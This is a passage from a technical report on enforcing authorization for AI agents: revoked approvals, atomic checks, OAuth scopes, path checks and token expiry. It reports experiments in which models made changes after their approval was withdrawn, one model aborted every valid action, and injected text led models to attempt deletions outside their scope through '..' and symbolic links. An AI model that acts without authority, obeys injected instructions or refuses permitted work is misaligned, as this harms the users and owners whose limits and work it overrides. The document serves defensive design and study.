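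| Premises (*P*) | the facts on which the permission depends are still true | the invoice is still the version that the permission names |
| Dependencies (*O*) | the steps that had to come first are complete | the warehouse has confirmed delivery |
| Binding (*b*) | the request matches the permitted effect | supplier, account and amount are the same |
| Eligibility (*e*) | the route by which the request arrived is still open | nobody has cancelled this branch of the job |

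Different parties usually know these facts. An approval service knows about the grant, the invoice system knows the current version, and the software that coordinates the agents knows which branches are still running. Each party signs a claim about its own part. A justification *J* = (*g*, *P*, *O*, *b*, *e*) for an effect *c* is valid under this formula, in which ∧ means "and":

```
Valid(J, c) =  Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J)
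             ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O)
             ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)
```

The first three conditions apply to the justification as a whole, and the last five are the rows of the table. *Shape* means that the justification must contain each part the policy requires exactly once. Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but it can leave out the other three parts where they don't apply. *Trusted* means that each claim must come from a party entitled to make it. *Coherent* means that all the claims must refer to the same justification.

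The service may carry out the effect if at least one justification passes in full:

```
Authorized(c) =  there is some J among the candidates with Valid(J, c)
```

If two managers have each approved a payment and one withdraws, the other's approval is still sufficient. But under the formula, the valid parts of two invalid justifications can't be combined into a valid one, an error that Santos-Grueiro calls evidence pooling. In his example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the change at that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still in force, but only for version 7.

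| | Still in force? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | yes | no |
| Approval 4 | no | yes |

Suppose the enforcement point checks separately for a grant in force and for a claim that names the current version. It finds the grant in approval 3 and the claim in approval 4, so it allows the change. Both facts are authentic and current, but no approval in force covers the ticket at version 8. Only the *Coherent* condition prevents this, because the two claims name different justifications.

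Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that the full formula rules the error out if the parties that sign claims are honest and never reuse an identifier, and the policy requires a claim about the version. Under those conditions, every justification the formula accepts contains a live grant given for the current version. Checking the parts one by one does not guarantee this. He also constructed a pooled approval in LangChain, where the *Coherent* condition blocked a change that went through without it. All his examples of pooling are constructed, and none of the 17 advisories involves it, so the danger is real in principle but nobody has yet shown it in a deployed product.

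*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cites two similar designs that other researchers developed at about the same time. AID-Guard validates an approved request again at the moment of commitment, and FAVA compares each proposed action with a graph of permissions and the evidence for them.

### Whether agents notice

The third premise is about behaviour, so it needs experiments. Santos-Grueiro tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

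His main study used 18 office-style tasks in which an agent reads a record, prepares a change and writes it to a local service. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, usually after the agent had prepared the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal in a third of the runs, received a factual notice with the result of the preparation in another third, and had a tool for querying the current status in the rest. Nothing checked the agent's calls before they reached the service. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without authority.

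| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it queried the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

The first column overstates how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the owner had withdrawn the approval or closed the route, and nothing the agent could read would have revealed it, so any agent that completed the task did so without authority. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, because the agent's ordinary reading tools would have shown the change. GPT still went ahead without authority in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13.

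Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused many requests under a cyber misuse category that also catches legitimate security work. Across the whole study, it refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are not a random sample. Fable answered 11 of the 14 revealing cases and went ahead in 6. Of all 36 planned runs without a signal, 18 ended in an unauthorized change, including one in which the change came before a refusal. Fable therefore failed in at least half of these runs, however the missing answers are counted.

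Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Qwen failed 15 times with notices, but these failures are less serious than the total suggests, because in 12 of them it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The third premise therefore holds with a qualification. Agents often miss a change that nobody reports to them, but good ones usually act on a clear and timely report.

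*STT-Arena* (2026), a test of tool use in changing environments, found a similar weakness. One of the main failures was that models kept following a plan after the environment had changed. They repeated the same tool calls with similar arguments without first checking the current state.

Developers may also miss the problem, because their tests count unauthorized changes as successes. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes records in a retailer's database, and added an account permission that the customer could withdraw. In one condition, the withdrawal came immediately before the agent's first change. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma each made the unauthorized change in all three of their runs, and Qwen did so in one. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 13 runs full marks because it checks only the final database. The models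 could hardly have avoided the unauthorized changes, because the withdrawal came too late for them to see. When a status query revealed the withdrawal, every model that received the notice left the record alone.

### Leaving the recheck to the model

Capability alone doesn't make a model look up its authority before every important action. In the table's runs with a status tool, Sonnet queried the tool in a third of its runs, and Fable in about half of those it answered. GPT queried it in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. GPT's result gives some support to the objection that a more capable model might check its own authority and make an outside check unnecessary.

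Coding tasks gave a worse result. Agents running in OpenHands had to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then test and publish the fix. The release instructions named a command for checking whether the approval to publish was still valid. In all 12 of their runs on the protected path, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish after a silent revocation without first running that command.

The outcome then depended on what the publication service checked. In a separate set of runs, the service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, and it accepted all 12 revoked publications. This follows from the design, since nothing checked the approval. All the published code passed its tests, so an ordinary evaluation would have recorded success. When the service checked the approval, it accepted all 12 legitimate publications and none of the revoked ones. Qwen and Gemma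 rarely got as far as publishing, even in runs where nothing changed, so their results are weak evidence about revocation.

An agent that checks for problems can also abort valid actions. In another of Santos-Grueiro's studies, the model received a validation result and had to commit or abort the action. GPT committed only 4 of the 215 actions flagged as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, saying it needed to check again, which the study didn't allow. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 actions flagged as invalid.

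To recheck correctly, a model also needs to know where the authority came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before its organization revokes a grant to the agent's manager. The export must stop if the agent's authority came only through the manager, but it may proceed if the organization had also granted the agent authority directly. The agent's permissions before the revocation are the same in both cases, so an agent that remembers only that it may export the data can't tell afterwards which case applies. Choi and colleagues proved that, among *N* agents and people below the owner, at least *N*(*N* − 1)/2 yes-or-no facts of this kind (45 when *N* is 10) can be invisible in the current permissions and still affect later decisions.

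They then tested models on pairs of such histories, counting a pair only when the model judged both correctly. Four open-weight models saw a short extract of the events and got 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. The same models got 15 or 16 right when they also received a current decision from a trusted source. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 right from the full history without a supplied decision. It got none right from extracts, but no model could have, because the two extracts in each pair were identical. A capable model can apparently work out its authority from a complete record, but an agent that has condensed its history to save space may no longer have one. Qwen and Gemma models got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right when they kept their own notes during a task, compared with 94 and 88 when they had the exact record.

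Choi and colleagues also compared giving a model advisory authorization results with enforcing those results through a gate outside the model. A Qwen model attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 runs under each condition, so the gate did not improve its judgement. All eight actions took effect when the result was only advisory, and none did when the gate enforced it.

Finally, a model can't recheck while it isn't running. LangChain shows the state of a record when the model requests a change, then waits for a person's approval and executes the change as soon as the approval arrives. If the owner alters the record during the wait, the model can't notice because it doesn't run again before the change executes. Santos-Grueiro tested 28 changes in this situation. LangChain alone applied all 28 without authority, and the check he added refused all 28 in matched runs.

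### The cost of checking every call

The usual reason for reusing an earlier check's result is performance. Santos-Grueiro's enforcement software, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for admitting a request, averaged over repeated runs on a desktop and on cloud machines. The complete operation took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond of that on average.

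These figures come from a comparison with a simpler program that made the same decisions from the same evidence. They measure the overhead of CommitGate's signed claims and its selection among justifications, not the total overhead of checking. For someone replacing a single check at the start, the more relevant figure is the time for the complete operation, which includes issuing an authorization at one service and using it at another. That took roughly a twentieth of a second, which is a noticeable delay for a database that handles thousands of writes a second but a small one for an agent that spends longer than that deciding what to do.

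A false refusal can be a bigger problem than the delay. In the LangChain tests, the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field that nobody had relied on invalidated the approval. This caused 16 refusals across the five models. Naming the relevant facts more narrowly fixes this. In a separate test with nine harmless changes, narrow claims let all nine actions through, while counters that changed whenever anything in the service did blocked all nine.

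A correct refusal also doesn't have to end the job. In the OpenHands tests, after the service blocked the three stronger models from publishing with revoked permission, they published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining run. The release instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the agents didn't have to find it on their own.

The enforcement point can check every call without asking Ana each time, because it can read the record of what she has already permitted. Frequent requests would tire her, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that they also encourage people to grant broad permissions that the system remembers.

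### The gap between the last check and the effect

Rechecking immediately before the system sends the call is much better than checking at 09:00, but it still leaves a gap. Suppose the payments tool confirms Ana's permission at 09:10, her revocation arrives ten milliseconds later, and the tool pays ten milliseconds after that. The payment is unauthorized even though the check was correct. According to MITRE, shortening the interval makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the problem. Any lock must be in place before the check, so that the resource can't change between the check and its use.

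Measures around the agent have so far reduced time-of-check to time-of-use failures only slightly. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks to test agents for these failures. Rewriting prompts, monitoring the outside state and fusing separate tools into one together reduced the share of executed runs with such a vulnerability from 12% to 8%.

Santos-Grueiro tested the gap in a system where one service held approvals and another held tickets. The table shows whether the ticket service applied the change. All 15 runs in each cell had the same outcome.

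| Situation | No check | Check of the ticket's version only | Recheck just before the call | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval still valid | applied | applied | applied | applied |
| Approval lost before the last check | applied | applied | refused | refused |
| Approval lost after the last check | applied | applied | applied | refused |
| Approval lost, but another one is valid | applied | applied | applied | applied |

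The models had prepared their requests before anything changed, so the situation and the type of check determined each result in advance. The runs show that the software followed its design, but they don't measure how often such races happen in practice. The third row counters the objection, because even a recheck just before the call failed to catch the change.

A service that holds both the approval and the record can close the gap between check and write with an atomic check, which does both in one indivisible operation. The service can lock the approval, check it, write the change and release the lock, or it can use a conditional write, which succeeds only if the approval record still has the expected value. A revocation then comes either before the operation, so the service refuses the change, or after it, so the change was authorized when it happened. Across three test services, an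 ordinary recheck let through 9 of 12 unauthorized effects, while atomic checks let through none and preserved all 12 authorized ones.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes another design of this kind. Each permitted action has a slot that starts as "issued". To begin the action, the executor must change the slot to "prepared" with a single compare-and-swap, an instruction that changes a value only if it still equals the expected one. A revocation changes the same slot to "revoked". Only one of these changes can succeed, so if the revocation happens first, the action can't start.

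Atomic checks are harder when two services are involved. Ana's company may record approvals in one system and make payments through another, and a lock in the payments tool can't stop Ana from changing the approval system. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived, single-use authorization that the approval service issues after checking the justification. The reservation names the exact effect it allows and the version of the record it applies to. The payments tool then checks the reservation and marks it as used in the same operation as the payment.

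This replaces a gap of unknown length with one that has a limit. Withdrawing an approval doesn't cancel a reservation the approval service has already issued, so the payment can still go through until the reservation expires. Let τ be the reservation's lifetime and ε the largest error of either service's clock. In the worst case, the approval service's clock is fast by ε, so it sets the expiry time ε too late, and the payments tool's clock is slow by ε, so it recognises the expiry another ε late. The payment can therefore take place up to τ + 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds.

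Santos-Grueiro proved this bound in Lean but tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only with simulated clock ticks. A reservation issued at tick 10 with expiry at tick 12 remained usable through tick 12 despite a revocation at tick 11, and the service refused it at tick 13. A system that needs revocation to take effect immediately must make its reservations revocable or have the two services commit together.

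A shorter reservation lifetime reduces the exposure, but more valid requests expire before they can finish. When sixteen workers shared one client program on a desktop, almost no request finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime, because the client typically took 342 milliseconds to present the reservation. With a separate client process for each worker on cloud machines, that delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of the requests finished in time. Those requests were for different records; when all sixteen workers targeted the same record, only one request succeeded, however long the reservations lasted, because the first write made the version named in the other fifteen obsolete.

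A further proof covers sequences of events in which people may revoke grants and change records between any two steps. It shows that every effect the service commits has a complete and current justification when it is committed, provided that no write bypasses the service and each commit is atomic. The result applies to one effect at a time so, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out, it can't rule out that another action under a revoked grant is still pending.

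The guarantee also holds only if the policy lists every relevant fact and the enforcement point receives true information about those facts. When Santos-Grueiro fed false information to the component that looks up current facts, the initial check passed in all three of his test services, and every change they applied was unauthorized.

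## Checking scope

An enforcement point can enforce only the limits that the credential contains, even if it has accurate information. OAuth and its extensions can express scope at four levels of detail: the service, a named permission, an operation on a particular object, and the values of individual arguments.

### From the service to the argument values

The coarsest limit on a token is its audience, the service it can be used with. The authorization server can set this limit only if it knows where the client plans to use the token. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) therefore defines a `resource` parameter, which the client uses to give the service's address when it requests a token. The Model Context Protocol requires its clients to send this parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it.

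A token can have several audiences, but Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name only one. Any service that receives a bearer token with several audiences can use it at the others, and every permission in the token applies at every service. If the accounting agent requested a single token with read and write permission for the payments tool and the invoice archive, it could write to the archive even if it only needed to read there. When one service hosts several companies' data, the address should also identify the company. Otherwise, one company's agent might use its token on another company's records.

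A scope string such as `payments:create` adds a named permission. The service decides what the name covers, and a broad name may include narrower ones. Putting Ana's limits into the names, as in `pay-supplier-b-up-to-200`, would take 400 names for 40 suppliers, five ceilings and two currencies. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and adds that no fixed name can express an instruction to pay a quarter of one's bank balance, because nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

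Structured permissions avoid a long list of scope names. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) lets a client send a data object in place of a string. In the paper's example, the object describes a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The authorization server asks the user to consent to these details, then makes them available to the payments tool, for instance inside the signed token or in the response to an introspection request.

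Every action listed in an object applies to every item listed in it. Suppose Ana wants an agent to make payments to supplier B but only to view past payments to supplier A. One object that lists both actions and both suppliers would also permit payments to supplier A, so her permission needs two objects. The standard leaves most of the content to each API's designer, so an object may stop at "pay supplier B" or go on to the fourth level, with limits on the amount, the currency and the account number.

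The table applies the four levels to wrongful calls by the invoice agent. Each column adds one level to those on its left.

| Wrongful call | Service | Named permission | Operation and object | Argument values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the token at the payroll system | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Cancel an earlier payment | allowed | refused | refused | refused |
| Pay supplier A €180 | allowed | allowed | refused | refused |
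| Pay supplier B €210 | allowed | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Pay supplier B €180, but into a stranger's account | allowed | allowed | allowed | refused |

Few products seem to reach the fourth level. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research systems, products and plugins, reports no limits finer than those on individual arguments, which Gemini CLI and Intercept have. It lists Claude Code, OpenClaw and Copilot CLI as having an allow or deny setting for each tool.

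### Comparing the arguments

An argument limit works reliably only if every enforcement point interprets it in the same way. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a draft standard that builds on structured permissions, defines a small set of constraint types for this purpose. The invoice agent's permission could look like this:

```
"create_payment": {
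  "supplier":  { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "supplier-b" },
  "account":   { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "DE02100100109307118603" },
  "currency":  { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "EUR" },
  "amount":    { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0,
                 "min_inclusive": false, "max": 200 },
  "reference": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" }
}
```

The type `exact` requires one particular value, `range` sets numerical bounds and `wildcard` accepts anything. The lower bound on the amount is necessary because a range with only a maximum would accept a payment of −€5,000, which a badly written tool might carry out as a transfer from the payee to the payer.

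Let *T* be the set of tools in the token, *C*ₜ the constraints on tool *t*, and *a* the arguments of a call to that tool. The test is then:

```
Permitted(t, a) =  t ∈ T
                 ∧ ( Cₜ is empty
                     ∨ ( a and Cₜ name the same arguments
                         ∧ every value in a satisfies its constraint ) )
```

An empty set of constraints lets the agent call the tool with any arguments, so an issuer who forgets to write constraints grants far more than intended. But once the token constrains one argument, the enforcement point must refuse any call that contains an unlisted argument or omits a listed one. Suppose a software update adds an optional `repeat` argument to the payments tool. A call to pay €180 every week would satisfy all five constraints above, but the enforcement point would refuse it because the token doesn't list `repeat`.

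The enforcement point may also find a constraint type it doesn't recognise, such as a new `business_hours` type that an older payments tool can't evaluate. It must refuse the call, because skipping the constraint would give the agent more authority than the issuer granted and would let an attacker escape a new limit by using a server that nobody had updated. This means legitimate calls also fail until somebody updates the server.

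Niyikiza requires enforcement points to ignore unknown fields at the top level of the token, though not unknown constraints. If an issuer puts a new limit at the top level instead of in the list of constraints, servers that don't support it won't enforce it.

Fixed limits can also allow calls the user didn't ask for, even when the enforcement point applies them perfectly. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Their system, PAuth, derives the permitted values from the task. The user submits a written task, and each service uses a language model once to translate the task into the calls that service should expect. If the task is to pay a quarter of a bank balance, the expected amount is the balance divided by four. The bank signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. Ordinary software then compares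 each call with the expected one, and PAuth asks the user about any call that doesn't match.

In a test with 100 tasks, PAuth stopped all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed a value, used an unnecessary tool or skipped a condition. When the task text spelled out every detail, the agent completed all 100 tasks without interrupting the user. With the original wording it completed 71, because the other 29 left out a value or referred to instructions stored elsewhere. "Pay the invoices that arrive this morning" is such a task, so Ana would have to answer questions or list the payments herself. PAuth also depends on correct translation at every service and on the user carefully reviewing each task before submitting it.

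### Finding the real target

Even an exact comparison can go wrong if the value in the call is only a name for something else. Suppose an agent is allowed to delete files in the folder `/invoices/b`. The simplest check is whether the path in the call starts with `/invoices/b`. A better check first resolves each `..`, which means "go up one folder", and then compares whole folder names. The most reliable of the three also follows symbolic links, which are file system entries that redirect to another location.

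| Path in the call | Real target | First characters | Whole folder names | Links followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/invoices/b/march.pdf` | supplier B's file | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `/invoices/b/../a/march.pdf` | supplier A's file | allowed | refused | refused |
| `/invoices/b-tax/march.pdf` | a tax record | allowed | refused | refused |
| `/invoices/b/old/march.pdf`, where `old` is a link to `/invoices/a` | supplier A's file | allowed | allowed | refused |

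Developers have made these mistakes in real software. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in the Filesystem server, a reference implementation for MCP. Symbolic links inside a permitted folder could give access to files outside it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a second flaw in the same server, which could accept a path because it began with the same characters as a permitted folder's path. An update fixed both flaws.

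Niyikiza's draft includes an illustrative path constraint that removes `..` and compares whole folder names but doesn't mention links. A developer who copied it would allow the last path in the table. Even a check that follows links leaves the gap between check and use that MITRE describes.

Payments raise the same problem. The payments tool may look up "supplier B" in its own records, and if someone has changed the account number there, a payment to the right supplier goes to the wrong account. The enforcement point should therefore check the account number that the tool will use against the credential's scope.

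Scope checks can also go wrong when the same value is written in different ways. Lodderstedt and colleagues rule out any clean-up of text before comparison, so an account number with spaces doesn't match the same number without them. This mismatch causes a false refusal if the credential lists permitted accounts but lets the payment through if it lists forbidden ones, which is a good reason to list permitted accounts.

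### A test with injected deletions

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested path checks on calls that language models produced. Self-arbitration means that the model itself decides which of two conflicting instructions to follow. In one experiment, Leong gave 29 model endpoints instructions to delete files and a conflicting rule to preserve a folder. The failure rate depended heavily on how Leong identified the target. On average, the models deleted the protected folder, or something inside it, in 1.21% of trials. When Leong later also counted deletions of a parent folder, which would destroy the protected folder too, the figure rose to 12.9%.

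In a second experiment, a gate outside the model decided whether to allow each deletion. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked with real files in a sandbox. In 150 trials, a record with a valid signature contained an injected deletion instruction. The software around the model held a token for deleting files in `/workspace/temp`, and the model never saw this token. The gate followed any links in the path of each deletion call and compared the result with the token's folder. If the gate refused, the model could try again, up to three model calls in total. Leong compared the files before and after each trial, so the results didn't depend on the gate's log.

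| Target in the injected text | Trials | Deletion attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the folder | 36 | 31 | no deletions |
| Outside, through `..` | 36 | 21 | no deletions |
| Outside, through a symbolic link | 36 | 34 | no deletions |
| Inside the folder | 42 | 41 | deletions in 31 trials |

Three of the attempts in the first row lacked a path. The other 83 attempts in the first three rows aimed outside the token's scope, and the gate refused them all. If each had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of 83 refusals would be (1 − *p*)⁸³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.5%. Leong gives 3.5% as the upper bound at 95% confidence but warns that the attempts were not independent, because they came from only 16 injected texts and three models. The gate is also deterministic, so repeating a path adds little evidence. The code handled the paths these models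 produced, but a determined attacker might find others.

A check that only cleaned up the text of the path, without following links, would have allowed all 34 attempts through a link. Leong replayed the calls against such a check and found that it would have permitted deletions outside the scope in 28 of the 36 trials.

In 31 of the 42 trials with a target inside the folder, the injected text caused a deletion, which the gate allowed because it was within the token's scope.

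The gate also left some operations unchecked. The tool for listing files passed the model's path directly to the operating system, so the tool didn't limit the agent to folders within its scope. Three calls by Gemini named a code-execution tool that the gate didn't cover. The sandbox ran nothing in response, but a real system might have. A gate should therefore refuse calls to any tool that nobody has classified.

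These figures come from the paper's October 2026 revision, in which Leong corrected or withdrew several claims from the August version. Leong has not released the code or data, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

### Asking for more scope

MCP's step-up flow lets a client ask for a scope that it lacks. Suppose the accounting agent starts with permission to view payments, `payments:read`, and then tries to make one:

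1. The payments tool returns a 403 response with the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope the call needs, `payments:create`.
2. The client combines this with the scopes it has already requested, which gives `payments:read payments:create`.
3. The client sends Ana to the authorization server, which asks her to approve the combined list.
4. The client retries the payment with the new token. If the payment still fails after a few attempts, the client gives up.

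The second step prevents an endless loop of approvals. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally, an engineer at the software company WunderGraph, tested an official example client that replaced its old scope with each new one. When it gained `employees:write`, it lost `employees:read`. The next read failed, the browser opened for another approval, and the new token could read but no longer write. Soormally proposed that clients combine the scopes, and the July 2026 specification includes that rule. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says that keeping earlier scopes is particularly useful for long-running agents, which may need more privileges as they work.

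However, the same rule means that a client's permissions only grow. If the client starts with the set of scopes *S*₀ and each refusal *i* adds a set *R*ᵢ, then after *n* refusals it requests:

```
Sₙ = S₀ ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ
```

No step in the flow removes a scope. An agent that needed to delete one supplier record at 09:05 may still have permission to delete records at 09:55, when it reads an invoice with an injected instruction. WorkOS, which sells login software, adds that a scope the user granted hours ago still passes the check, and that MCP has no standard way to ask whether the user is still present.

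The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns against broad tokens because a thief can use one on unrelated tools, and revoking it interrupts everything the agent is doing. The guidance recommends starting with a small set of low-risk scopes. But if the server's first response doesn't specify which scopes are necessary, the client requests every scope the server lists, which can result in the kind of broad token the guidance warns against.

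Asking for fresh consent before each operation would avoid the accumulation, but Ana would receive a request for each of her forty invoices. For low-risk reading, accumulation is probably less of a problem than the repeated requests. For payments and deletions, it is better to separate what Ana has approved from what each token permits. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that a client can request an access token with fewer permissions than the user granted, without changing the original grant. The accounting agent could keep Ana's approval for deletions but leave that permission out of the tokens it uses to read invoices, so a thief who copied one of those tokens couldn't delete anything with it.

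This separation doesn't help if the host automatically fetches a wider token whenever the model calls the delete tool, because injected text can cause that call too. High-risk permissions should therefore end soon after the operation that needed them. OWASP's *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep* (2025) similarly recommends time-limited scopes and rechecking permissions during long-running tasks.

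Scope strings also limit what Ana can approve in a step-up request. If the invoice agent tries to pay €210, a response that names `payments:create` doesn't help, because the agent already has that scope. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) adds an equivalent error for structured permissions, in which the service can return an object describing the missing permission. The client can use that object directly in its next request. Ana could then approve one payment of €210 to supplier B without raising the limit for other payments.

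Not all clients let users approve an extra scope during a session. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that it offered no way to do this, so the user had to log out completely and give consent again.

Step-up is harder still when no user is present. If the accounting agent acts for Ana while she is asleep, nobody can approve the request. A client that acts on its own behalf has no user to ask, and Model Context Protocol lets it either attempt the step-up or stop immediately. If it attempts the step-up, the authorization server decides using a policy that an administrator set in advance. If that policy grants whatever the client requests, the refusal only delays the call briefly.

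For unattended work, it is safer to fix the scope beforehand, treat a 403 response as final and hold the payment until Ana can decide. The authorization server may also be able to contact her on another device through a backchannel request, which can include the structured details of the payment. She might not reply until after 10:00, when the agent's original permission will have expired.

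## Checking expiry

The enforcement point needs only the token and a clock to check whether the token has expired, so the check works even if Ana and the authorization server are both out of reach. However, the authorization server sets the expiry time when it issues the token, and later events don't change it.

### The time test

Besides the issue time (`iat`) and expiry time (`exp`) shown earlier, Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defines a not-before time (`nbf`), the earliest moment at which a server may accept the token. If Ana approves the payments the evening before, a not-before time of 09:00 stops the agent from starting overnight. Because two machines' clocks rarely agree exactly, a server may allow some leeway, usually no more than a few minutes. With a leeway of *m*, the test is:

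```
nbf − m  ≤  now  <  exp + m
```

The standard is less strict about the issue time, which it describes only as a way to determine a token's age. *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, a report about the login standard OpenID Connect, notes that software libraries differ on tokens that appear to come from the near future. A new token may therefore work at one tool and fail at another whose clock is a few seconds slow. The draft by Niyikiza settles the matter with three further conditions:

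```
iat  ≤  now + 30 seconds
iat  <  exp  ≤  iat + maximum lifetime
now  <  exp
```

Niyikiza recommends a tolerance of 30 seconds and a maximum lifetime of 90 days, with much shorter lifetimes in practice. The maximum protects against careless issuers. A server that enforced it would refuse a token like Bertocci's example, which lasts about 245 days.

The draft allows no leeway on expiry, but other software does. Rust's jwt-compact library allows 60 seconds by default. A payments tool with that setting would accept the invoice agent's token, which expires at 09:15, until 09:16. If the tool's clock also ran 20 seconds slow, the token would work for another 20 seconds. Below, *s* stands for the total extra time from leeway and clock error.

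### Four things that can expire

Suppose the company's authorization server gives the accounting agent a 30-day refresh token and five-minute access tokens instead of the one-hour token shown earlier. Four different end times now apply to the same job.

| What ends | When | Who can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | 09:05, unless the agent renews it | the payments tool |
| Refresh token | in 30 days | the authorization server |
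| Grant (Ana's permission) | 10:00 | the authorization server, if it recorded the limit |
| Task | when the agent has paid the last invoice, say 09:40 | the host or Ana |

The payments tool sees only the access token's expiry time. If the agent presents a fresh token at 09:50, the time test passes, although the task ended ten minutes earlier. The authorization server can at least keep access tokens within the grant by choosing the earlier of two times, where *L* is the normal token lifetime:

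```
exp = min(now + L, end of the grant)
```

A token issued at 09:58 then expires at 10:00 instead of 10:03. The refresh token should expire at 10:00 too, because it has no legitimate use after that.

Expiry at the end of a task is harder to enforce because nobody knows in advance when the task will end. Some component has to report that it has ended, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists task completion and workflow cancellation among the events that should trigger revocation. It also recommends giving each agent a stable identity record and narrow, short-lived authority. An agent can then keep its name and owner from one job to the next without keeping its permissions.

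*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design that keeps agents' keys in secure hardware, separates the longer-lived permission from the token. A person approves a mandate, which has its own expiry, and the service issues a short-lived access token only after verifying the mandate. When the mandate expires, the agent's credential ends as well.

### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

If expiry is the only control, a withdrawn token works until its time runs out. For a token of lifetime *L* that Ana withdraws at age *a*, the exposure is:

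```
exposure = L − a + s
```

If she is equally likely to withdraw it at any age, the average of *a* is *L*/2, so the average exposure is *L*/2 + *s*. The longest exposure is *L* + *s*, which occurs if she withdraws it just after issue. Shorter token lifetimes reduce both figures but require more renewals. If *N* agents work continuously and each renews its token when it expires, the authorization server handles *N*/*L* renewals per unit of time. The table uses one minute for *s* and 10,000 agents.

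| Token lifetime | Average exposure | Worst case | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 31 minutes | 61 minutes | about 3 |
| 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6 minutes | about 33 |
| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes | about 167 |

Shortening the lifetime from 60 minutes to five multiplies the load by twelve and cuts the average exposure by almost nine-tenths, which looks worthwhile. Shortening it further to one minute is less worthwhile, because it multiplies the load by five again and saves only two minutes of exposure. Most of the remaining exposure then comes from *s*, so synchronizing the clocks and reducing the leeway is a more efficient way to lower it.

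Clients often renew early so that a token doesn't expire during a call. If an agent replaces each five-minute token after four minutes, the newest token is two minutes old on average when Ana withdraws it. The average exposure rises from 3.5 to 4 minutes, and the load rises to about 42 renewals a second. If all 10,000 agents start at 09:00, their renewals arrive together every few minutes unless the operator staggers them.

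Even 42 renewals a second is a small load compared with introspection on every call. If each agent made a call every ten seconds, the authorization server would have to answer 1,000 queries a second.

### When renewal cancels the benefit

Agents often work for longer than their tokens last. An eight-hour job with five-minute tokens needs 96 of them, and no user will approve each one, so the host renews them automatically. The exposure formula holds only if renewal fails once Ana has withdrawn her permission. If the authorization server checks only that the refresh token is genuine and current, the agent can get new access tokens for 30 days, and each will pass the expiry check.

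Before renewing a credential, the server should therefore repeat the checks behind the original grant: that the permission is still in force, that Ana still has the right to give it, and that the task is still open. The server should also check whether the agent has changed, since *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* counts a new prompt or model as a reason to revoke.

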